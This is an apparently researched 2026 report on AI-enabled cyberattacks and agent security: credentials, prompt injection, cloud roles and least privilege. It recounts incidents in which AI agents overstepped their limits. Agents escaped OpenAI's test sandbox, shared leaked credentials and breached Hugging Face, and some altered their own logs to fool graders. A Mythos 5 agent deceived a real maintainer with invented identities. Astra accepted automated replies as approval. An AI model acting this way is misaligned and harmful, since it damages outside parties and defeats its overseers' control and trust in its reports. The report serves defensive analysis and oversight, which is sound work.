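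Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026. The rate was 11 a month earlier in the year and averaged eight a month in 2025. In September, Sanabria had seen no increase in zero-day use, but this count is a reason to revise that view. If exploited zero-days turned up independently at a rate of 11 a month, 22 or more would turn up by chance in only about one month in 450. They aren't fully independent, because one campaign may use several, but chance alone is still an unlikely explanation.

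The count doesn't show that AI caused the rise. Attackers may have used AI to find more flaws, defenders may have used it to notice more attacks, or both may have happened.

### The race to fix PHP

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were repaired.

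Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. Producing something that looks like an exploit is much easier than producing one that works. The false ones may even have wasted some attackers' time. But even one working exploit can be dangerous if it spreads, because other attackers can copy it.

By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). So working exploits existed within five days. The limited damage may reflect how hard the flaws were to use, or how quickly website owners reacted, so it doesn't prove that the threat was small.

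### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

Simulated networks mostly lack defenders, so an intrusion into a working company is a useful comparison. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026) gives both accounts.

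Anthropic and Cathedral agree that an intrusion took place but disagree about how serious it was. Anthropic said that Cathedral overstated the risk and broke the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. As a security start-up, Cathedral benefits if the intrusion looks serious, while Anthropic benefits if it looks minor, so the points they agree on deserve the most weight.

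Those points still matter, because Anthropic has more reason than most companies to expect such an attack. But one success doesn't show how often the agents would succeed elsewhere, and an attack through a supplier's software is partly a test of the supplier's security.

### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic can ban an account and OpenAI can restrict who uses a model, but neither option exists once a developer has released a model's weights, the files needed to run it. After a closed model is released, defenders therefore have until the release of an equally capable open model to prepare.

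AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this lag by finding the closed model that each new open model matched and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The range of four to seven months therefore spans the results of two kinds of test and is not a margin of error. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few simulated networks.

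For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI didn't offer the lag as a forecast, and said the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The result therefore doesn't support extending the trend, or adding four to seven months to April and expecting a downloadable equal of Mythos Preview between August and November. By late November, AISI had posted no newer estimate on its blog.

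UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, shows how much the estimated lag behind leading American models depends on the test. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so by this measure the lag was about five months. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

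Kimi K3 was much further behind at building exploits. It failed to run its own code through any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the leading models succeeded with 20 on average. The agencies called the assessment preliminary because the way the model was hosted let them run only some of their tests. They also noted that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights, so users can now run the model on their own machines.

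Price matters as well as ability. At list prices, a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt.

AISI probably slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Attackers who download a model can take as long as they like to adapt it, and no developer will have a record of what they do with it.

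### Missing attacks and borrowed credit

The fully automated system that Google found already combined leading commercial models with models running on the attackers' own machines. As more of this work moves to private machines, developers' threat reports will cover less of it. A fall in reported cases could then mean either that attackers had given up or that they had stopped using monitored accounts.

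The known cases are a biased sample, because careful operations are harder to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 clumsy operations and 100 careful ones, and that developers detect 60 of the clumsy ones and 10 of the careful ones. Then 86% of the 70 known operations would be clumsy, compared with half of all operations. Google's analysts observed that the automated tools they studied left noisy traces. That may be typical of attacks by AI agents, or only of the ones that investigators catch.

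The opposite error is to credit AI for attacks that would have succeeded without it. Criminals used stolen passwords and unpatched systems to break into companies long before language models existed. Anthropic tries to estimate how much speed, scale and depth AI added in its September cases, but nobody can rerun a real attack without the model. Anthropic also reports that a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious intrusions.

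## Risks of giving models access to APIs, cloud services and compute

Several of the attackers that Anthropic caught in 2026 used stolen credentials. Many organisations now deliberately give AI agents credentials so that the agents can answer email, repair software or pay invoices. With this access, an agent can do serious damage without any skill at hacking. If an agent with permission to delete databases misidentifies one as obsolete, it may destroy the company's records, whereas a chatbot that made the same mistake would only give a wrong answer.

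The possible damage depends on the kind of access. An API is an interface that lets one program use another, such as a payment service. An agent with an API credential can use that service as the credential's owner. A cloud role is a set of permissions over rented storage and machines, which lets an agent read, change or create them. Compute is processing power, which lets an agent keep trying for longer or run many copies of itself at once.

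### The tools developers give to agents

AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. The researchers sorted the tools by whether they read information, analyse it, or change something, for example by running code or sending a message. The share of monthly downloads that went to tools that change things rose from 24% to 65% over that period.

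General-purpose tools for open settings such as the web rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads were of tools that can take actions. General-purpose tools are harder to limit than single-purpose ones because a browser, for example, can reach almost anything its user can. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, where mistaken payments may be impossible to reverse.

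Download counts don't measure how often agents take these actions or how often the actions go wrong, and the survey doesn't cover tools that companies keep private. Software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of downloads, so payments are probably still a small part of what agents do. This is only mildly reassuring, because programmers' agents often work close to the credentials and cloud accounts their company depends on.

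### Credentials that let an agent act as someone

A service that receives a valid credential usually can't tell whether a person, an agent or a thief sent it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes the common weaknesses in how organisations manage agents' access. Organisations often grant wider permissions than the task requires. A calendar assistant, for instance, may be able to read everyone's meetings when it needs only the user's. Some organisations check permissions only when they install the agent, so it may keep access it no longer needs. And if several agents share a key that never expires, anyone who steals it can use it until somebody notices.

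An agent may also have more permissions than the person giving it orders. That person can then use the agent to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. In an invented example from the guidance, a company gives a procurement agent access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then have the agent alter contracts and approve payments. These approvals appear in the log as routine actions by a trusted agent, so a company that looks only for break-ins would miss the fraud.

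The American standards agency NIST recommends an approach called zero trust. As TechInformed explains, a system should check identity and permission before it allows access, and should not trust a request just because of its network location or who owns the machine. It is less settled how to apply this to agents. CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Cybersecurity GenAI Chatbot* (2026) reports that in February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre was still planning its work on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions.

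### Text that an agent takes as an instruction

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection exploits this with hostile text. For example, if an email assistant reads a message that contains instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger, it might use its own credential to do so, and the stranger would not need one.

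In September, OWASP (2026), a community that publishes guidance on software security, released a new list of the ten main risks to language-model applications. Prompt injection is still first, but that ranking depends heavily on opinion. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a community vote counted for 75% and data from 7,714 incidents for 25%, and prompt injection would not have made the top ten on the incident data alone. OWASP attributes the low incident ranking to years of defensive work that have stopped many attacks. Victims may also fail to notice that text caused their agent's mistake.

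The evidence is firmer for excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than it should have. This risk rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's ranking, and the vote and the incident data gave consistent results.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones. In OpenAI's automated tests of attacks through outside content, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model. But an agent facing a thousand independent attacks of similar quality would still have about an 88% chance of obeying at least one (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88).

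The security firm Gray Swan tested the models with 1,810 attacks. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from contests held between January and April 2026, months before Astra's release, so attacks designed for Astra may succeed more often. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, advises organisations to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be tricked, and to limit what it can access.

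### Cloud roles and AISI's test of its own platform

A cloud role can be far more powerful than a key to one service, because cloud customers can create machines, copy databases and issue new credentials by sending commands. An agent whose role lets it grant permissions may be able to give itself any permission it lacks. Even limiting an agent's role protects the rest of the account only if the barriers between users work.

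AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week test of those barriers on a separate copy of AISI's research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy contained no real data, but the findings applied equally to the original. The testers assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and wanted other researchers' data or credentials.

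Several models were used in three ways: a coding agent reviewed the source code, an autonomous agent probed the running platform, and a security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran. Code review was the easiest to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws. It also took the most staff time, because experienced engineers had to work out which reports mattered. Some reports described deliberate design choices, and others described problems that another part of the system already prevented.

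The autonomous agent and the researcher-led work both found a mistake in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. One model found this route for under £150. AISI doesn't say how many attempts failed, but model usage for the whole project cost under £1,000, so the failures can't have added much. AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed the route.

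AISI's staff build secure environments for AI agents as part of their job, yet they had given ordinary users more access than they intended. AISI had a similar but smaller surprise in April, when it put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its platform. Despite initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

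### Compute and runaway spending

Extra compute raises a model's success rate, as the tests with larger token budgets showed, and this helps an agent with a harmful goal as much as one with a useful goal. It also costs money, and a faulty agent could run up a large bill before anyone checks. Suppose the agent splits its task between two new copies of itself, and every copy does the same. At a dollar per copy, the bill would be $2,046 after ten rounds and more than $65,000 after fifteen.

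The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar fault, in which agents keep making new plans and passing work to each other until the system runs short of resources. An outsider can also cause this deliberately by sending requests that take a lot of compute to process. OWASP calls the risk unbounded consumption and moved it from tenth place to sixth this year. A broad cloud role makes the problem worse, because an agent allowed to create machines can use compute outside its own budget.

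### A worked example with one storage folder

Suppose a company wants an agent to read the invoices in one storage folder each night and write a summary. The folder is one of 200 in a cloud project that also contains the customer database. An engineer in a hurry might give the agent a role that covers the whole project, with a key that never expires. A more careful engineer would have a separate service issue a token that lets the agent read only that folder and expires after 15 minutes.

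| What goes wrong | Project-wide role, permanent key | Read-only token for one folder |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a mistake | It could delete any folder, damage the database or start expensive machines | It could misread an invoice and write a wrong summary |
| An invoice contains hostile instructions | The agent could copy customer data, alter files or create new credentials for the attacker | The agent could write a false summary, or disclose the invoices if it has a way to send them out |
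| The credential leaks | The finder could do all of this until somebody cancels the key | The finder could read the invoices until the token expires |

A token that expires after 15 minutes can't fully protect the invoices, because the agent has to read them and a program can copy a folder much faster than that. The company also has to limit which addresses the agent can contact, so that hostile text can't cause the agent to send the invoices elsewhere. The service that issues the tokens needs wide permissions of its own, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. If it gives the agent a token for any folder the agent requests, the tokens add very little protection.

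### Agents that overstep without being tricked

An agent can also misuse its access when no attacker is present. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI models through simulated hacking tests for AISI. The instructions specified which networks the model could attack. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and a summary of the work so far showed that every earlier attempt had failed. Other AI models simulated the computers and people, so no real systems or people were at risk.

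The researchers tested whether the model would attempt a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker gets malicious code into outside software that the target uses. They ran 100 scenarios five times each and switched off the safeguards that would probably have blocked much of this behaviour.

Astra reached the stage of delivering malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, but it was tested on fewer scenarios. Astra sometimes invented false identities or made harmless contributions before the malicious one. Its higher rate than Sol's may partly reflect greater skill rather than less restraint. Many runs ended because the model couldn't get past a website's checks on new accounts, and a more capable model would probably get past them more often.

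Souly and colleagues looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing. Astra asked the operator for permission in 82% of those runs, which neither earlier model ever did. The same automated reply always told it to go on and use its best judgement. Astra treated this reply as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was automated.

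The researchers then added a sentence to the same ten scenarios, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The number of runs that reached the final stage fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. An explicit rule helps a great deal, but with so few runs, the true rate under that rule could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

The main reason to doubt these results is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and sometimes used that to justify its attacks. It might behave better around real people. But it also attacked targets that it had earlier called probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. In one run, it decided that a file's fingerprint was fake because it miscounted its 64 characters as 63.

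OpenAI describes an earlier, less realistic version of the test in which the behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The rate was higher in the later version, but better realism would probably have lowered it if Astra attacked only because it recognised the simulation. This suggests that Astra had other reasons to attack, though the evidence is weak because AISI may have changed the scenarios or the way it counted.

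In OpenAI's own tests, including the decoy test, Astra respected limits better than Sol. Another test began just after an automatic reviewer had refused a command. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's rate is about one task in 1,600, so a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day would see about six cases daily. In one flagged task, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications and used a service's secret key to read messages without asking. In another, it set up a helper to run every hour, enabled every available action and turned off the approval step. The monitor flagged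 Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left those tasks out, Astra still had fewer serious flags than Sol.

AISI's and OpenAI's results are compatible, because AISI designed situations to provoke bad behaviour while OpenAI's replay measured ordinary work. Much of the bad behaviour in AISI's test also depended on a gap in the instructions, since adding one sentence removed most of it. The original instructions didn't mention the internet, and OpenAI says that models overstep in coding tasks partly because they assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

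OpenAI's tests fit this explanation less well. Astra looked for a way round explicit warnings and access errors in 19% of runs, yet it never attacked the decoys, even though no explicit ban protected them and it had to use its own judgement. Perhaps its training, which penalised cheating and unauthorised actions, taught it to leave test equipment alone more reliably than it taught it to leave strangers alone. A company that gives an agent open internet access should therefore plan for AISI's result, even if OpenAI's is more typical of daily use.

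### What the protections cost

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task needs. Someone has to work these out in advance, but agents are useful partly because they can do tasks when nobody has planned every step. An agent that unexpectedly needs a second folder has to stop and wait for permission. After a few such delays, staff may be tempted to grant everything at once. In the agencies' invented example, the company gave its procurement agent broad access to avoid such delays.

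Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a leak, but a task that runs for 15 hours may need dozens of renewals. If the service that issues the credentials fails, every agent that depends on it stops.

A list of permitted network destinations restricts an agent however it interprets its instructions. If a real test network allowed connections only to the listed targets, an agent that misread the rules still couldn't contact an outside developer. But a programming agent needs to download software and read documentation, and some sites that provide these also accept uploads. The company may have to allow reading from a site but block posting to it, which takes more work to set up and maintain.

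Human approval is most useful for irreversible actions, such as deleting records or sending money. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving everything takes more than three hours. If 2% of those actions are irreversible, approving only those eight takes four minutes. A reviewer is also more likely to read each request when there are eight than when there are 400. The agencies advise that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

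Telling an agent when to ask for approval is a weaker safeguard than making the system wait for it. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, written instructions about when to seek confirmation cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Even with these instructions, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests. A payment system that requires approval could stop these, but the approval has to come from a person because Astra often accepted an automated reply.

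A spending limit protects a company's budget better than it protects its data. The route through AISI's platform cost less than £150 to find, and a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost about as much. A limit low enough to prevent either would also cut off many of the long tasks that companies want agents to do. Limiting how fast an agent can act also helps, because it gives people time to notice a problem.

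Logging rarely stops an action, but it helps people find out what happened and undo it. Agents produce such large and repetitive logs that important entries are easy to miss. During AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. The agencies recommend that agents have no permission to alter logs. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent that installs security updates also deletes the firewall logs when asked, because its permissions allow it.

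Automatic monitoring can interrupt a task before it does harm, but it also interrupts harmless tasks. OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or its coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. When a program uses Astra through the API, the task ends because there is no user present to review the action.

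### The case for broad access

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice rules out much of the security work for which agents are most valuable. AISI's agent found the gap between users because it could run commands on a working copy of the platform and try to cross from one user's area to another's. An agent whose token only covered one folder couldn't have done that. The model that only read source code needed less access, but it gave engineers more false leads. Attackers will look for such gaps anyway, using agents that aren't limited to one folder.

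Defenders can often get the benefits of broad access at lower risk by giving a model broad access to a copy of their system, as AISI did. The copy must closely resemble the original, which costs money, and must have no working connection to real data or customers. Some problems appear only in the live system, and a company may reasonably let an agent investigate those with broad access for a few hours while a person watches. Broad access is harder to justify for routine work. An agent that installs security updates needs permission to install approved updates on every machine, but not to delete anything unrelated to them.

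Deciding how much access to give is harder for testers, because too little can make a dangerous model look safe. Human attackers download tools and look things up while they work, so an agent without internet access may fail for reasons that wouldn't hinder a criminal. According to OpenAI, AISI turned on live internet access in one of its simulated networks for this reason, and the agents in that test went on to act against real people and organisations in July 2026.

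## Incidents in which agents under test reached outside systems

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but in the same month they reached it and broke into another company. AISI's incident did little damage, less than OpenAI's, but it raises the harder question of whether the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

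### What OpenAI's agents had, and what they reached

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent must turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no internet access and no approved way to contact the other agents. But it could download software packages from a service inside OpenAI's research network, which could reach the internet to fetch them. As testers often do, OpenAI had left out the filters and other safeguards it uses in its public products.

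From 8 July, agents exploited flaws in the package service to get onto the internet. On 10 July, one of them found 14 user credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Somebody had left them in a public dataset, and all 14 allowed changes on Hugging Face's platform. The agent shared the credentials with the other agents.

OpenAI's technical report describes the intrusion that followed, between 11 and 13 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process users' datasets. They took full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of private data. They went from the first worker to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 automated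 actions over two and a half days, or about five a minute.

Hugging Face was the main victim but not the only one. Agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used someone's account at another service to store files. Modal said its own platform had not been compromised.

This intrusion is better evidence of hacking ability than results from most simulated networks. The agents broke into a working company, Hugging Face, from outside, whereas on AISI's Zero Energy range the models started inside the network and nobody was watching. The leaked credentials helped the agents start, but they also had to find and exploit unreported flaws. However, hundreds of agents with very large token budgets carried out the intrusion, so it doesn't show what one agent could do alone. OpenAI describes the environments its agents attacked as "hardened", but the term is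 imprecise both here and in its safety framework.

### Two months of warnings

The earliest signs came from ordinary work. On 8 May, during training, an agent attacked the package service to try to reach online files that it needed for a spreadsheet but couldn't open. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking other agents for a missing scientific file. More agents found such notes and added their own, eventually creating a message board.

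OpenAI had given its agents one shared credential for downloading software from the package service. The agents used it to leave each other messages, so they didn't need an exploit. Under least privilege, the credential would have allowed only downloads.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and a team inside OpenAI had noticed both this and the message board. In a separate training task that month, agents used six exposed Hugging Face credentials belonging to strangers to create a repository on the site. This happened six weeks before the July intrusion at the same company, but OpenAI has found no connection between the two incidents.

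The warnings became more serious in June. On the 26th, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the test and the message board. They decided, two weeks before the intrusion, that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports this decision.

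On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the package service offline. Staff investigated, found that agents had taken it over, removed the shared credential from new work and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage didn't know how significant the messages between agents were, so they repaired the damaged service, which was a sensible but incomplete response. OpenAI then restarted the tests, which gave a new set of agents the same very hard tasks and therefore the same reasons to get out of the test environment.

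### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

Activity inside OpenAI's network set off the company's own alarm on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began and six days after it ended. By then, agents had taken control of a research cluster on that network. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

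If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack, because its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package service. But a company that tests dangerous abilities should be able to detect when a test has gone wrong without relying on a victim to report it.

### The 198 tasks that no model had solved

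Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These are 22% of the benchmark, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI concludes that agents that couldn't solve their tasks rarely gave up and kept looking for other ways to pass. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to find the board and join in, so part of the 47-fold difference may reflect the extra time that hard tasks take. In practice the two causes occur together, because an agent that keeps trying to pass a task it can't solve also works longer.

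Nobody knows how many of the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models never solved are impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw, but the unsolved tasks make up only 22%. The estimate may be too high, or the models may have solved some of the other 700 tasks through a different flaw, which was possible because OpenAI's version of the test checked only for the correct flag.

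The agents at OpenAI had read about the AI judge that makes this check in the published benchmark. Most of them had already got their flags by cheating, so they tried to learn how the judge worked and how to fool it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that this was a more important motive for attacking Hugging Face than finding proper solutions. OpenAI's version had no such judge, so the attack couldn't have improved any agent's score.

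### What METR and Redwood found

Two of those three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

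Most of the agents OpenAI had launched never found the board. There were tens of thousands of them, and if that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% found it. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board joined it, typically after acknowledging in their reasoning that it was out of bounds. A few refused and called it unethical. One agent hesitated over whether it had authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent told it to. GPT-6 Astra later similarly accepted an automated reply as approval in AISI's simulations.

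Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, always as small and obvious tests. When the agents explained why, they said they wanted to fool the automatic grader, not a human reader. The investigators couldn't rule out having missed subtler tampering.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators say Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whatever agent it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their account, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The broad picture is probably right, because the messages survive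 and OpenAI's own account matches it. The finer claims about motives are less certain.

### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards around its public products would have caught this behaviour, and it gives three pieces of evidence. Its filters flag ExploitGym answers as dangerous. An automatic reviewer, which customers can use to check risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the records that OpenAI tried it on. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and harness from its products, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell more than 100-fold.

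These safeguards make a repeat in ordinary use much less likely, but even a hundredfold reduction could still leave many agents attacking if somebody launches tens of thousands. It would have cut the 700 agents that joined the attack to seven, and one agent was enough to find the 14 credentials. The true effect might be larger, because each agent would have had fewer others to join. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and nobody outside the company has checked them, because METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards work.

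OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident, so detecting this incident is a weak test of the system. Staff also have to act on an alert, and on 27 June the test continued even though the alarm had gone off and staff had correctly identified its source.

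The new rules address this more directly than the new monitoring does. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI had applied that rule on 27 June and classed the alert as that severe, the test would have stopped, because staff already knew the alarm was real.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and related models over the following days. It reported on 23 July that all work with these models had ended, then found one more version still running on 29 July. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

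High-risk work now runs without direct or indirect internet access and can use only a controlled service that supplies cached pages. Two separate layers of network controls have to fail before an agent can reach outside systems. OpenAI also requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

Training is also changing, which may matter most in the long run. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting round obstacles it should have left alone, and that the model did this more often as training went on. OpenAI is now building tasks that reward a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. An agent trained this way would have had less reason to attack anyone.

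### AISI's test with the internet switched on

AISI's incident began less than a week after OpenAI announced its own. The institute was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, and ran seven models on them for 122 attempts in total. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two models about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore closer to a few connected episodes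 than to nine separate decisions.

In the most serious episode, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers and used several invented people to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though some of the agents' actions had limited effects. For example, a member of the public opened suspicious code inside an isolated environment. AISI admits that several cases only narrowly avoided harm, and that this depended on people being careful.

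On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and AISI stopped every run within about an hour. By then, the agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. A general security system caught them, because AISI had no monitoring of the test itself as it ran.

As at OpenAI, some agents had reason to think they couldn't pass honestly. AISI had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly concluded that no solution existed within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where the instructions were correct. AISI also hadn't told the agents what they mustn't do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, citing the institute's technical report. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. In its later simulations with GPT-6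 Astra, one sentence about scope removed most of the attacks, which suggests that the omission mattered a great deal.

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access. It is adding finer controls to its simulated networks, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. On 1 October 2026, AISI described its progress and the remaining work. The setup error on Zero Energy showed that mistakes are still possible under the new arrangements.

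### Did the agent know that the people were real?

In August AISI said it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions had real effects, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. This matters because an agent that knowingly deceives a real person has a worse problem than one that sincerely mistakes the person for part of a puzzle and needs better information.

In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined why the model had acted as it did. The researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran Mythos 5 in it again. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the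 problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

In these replications the people really were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even though its reasons were bad. The finding is worrying because the same reasons would have led it to the same conclusion about real people, as they apparently did in July. The model's answers to the direct questions show that it had enough information to work out that the attack could hurt someone. They don't quite prove that it knew what it was doing, because an answer to a question needn't reflect what the model took into account during a long task.

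Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because testers who excused every attack that came with such a remark would excuse the models that are worst at telling a test from the real world. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could likewise let an attack through because the model had called it part of an exercise.

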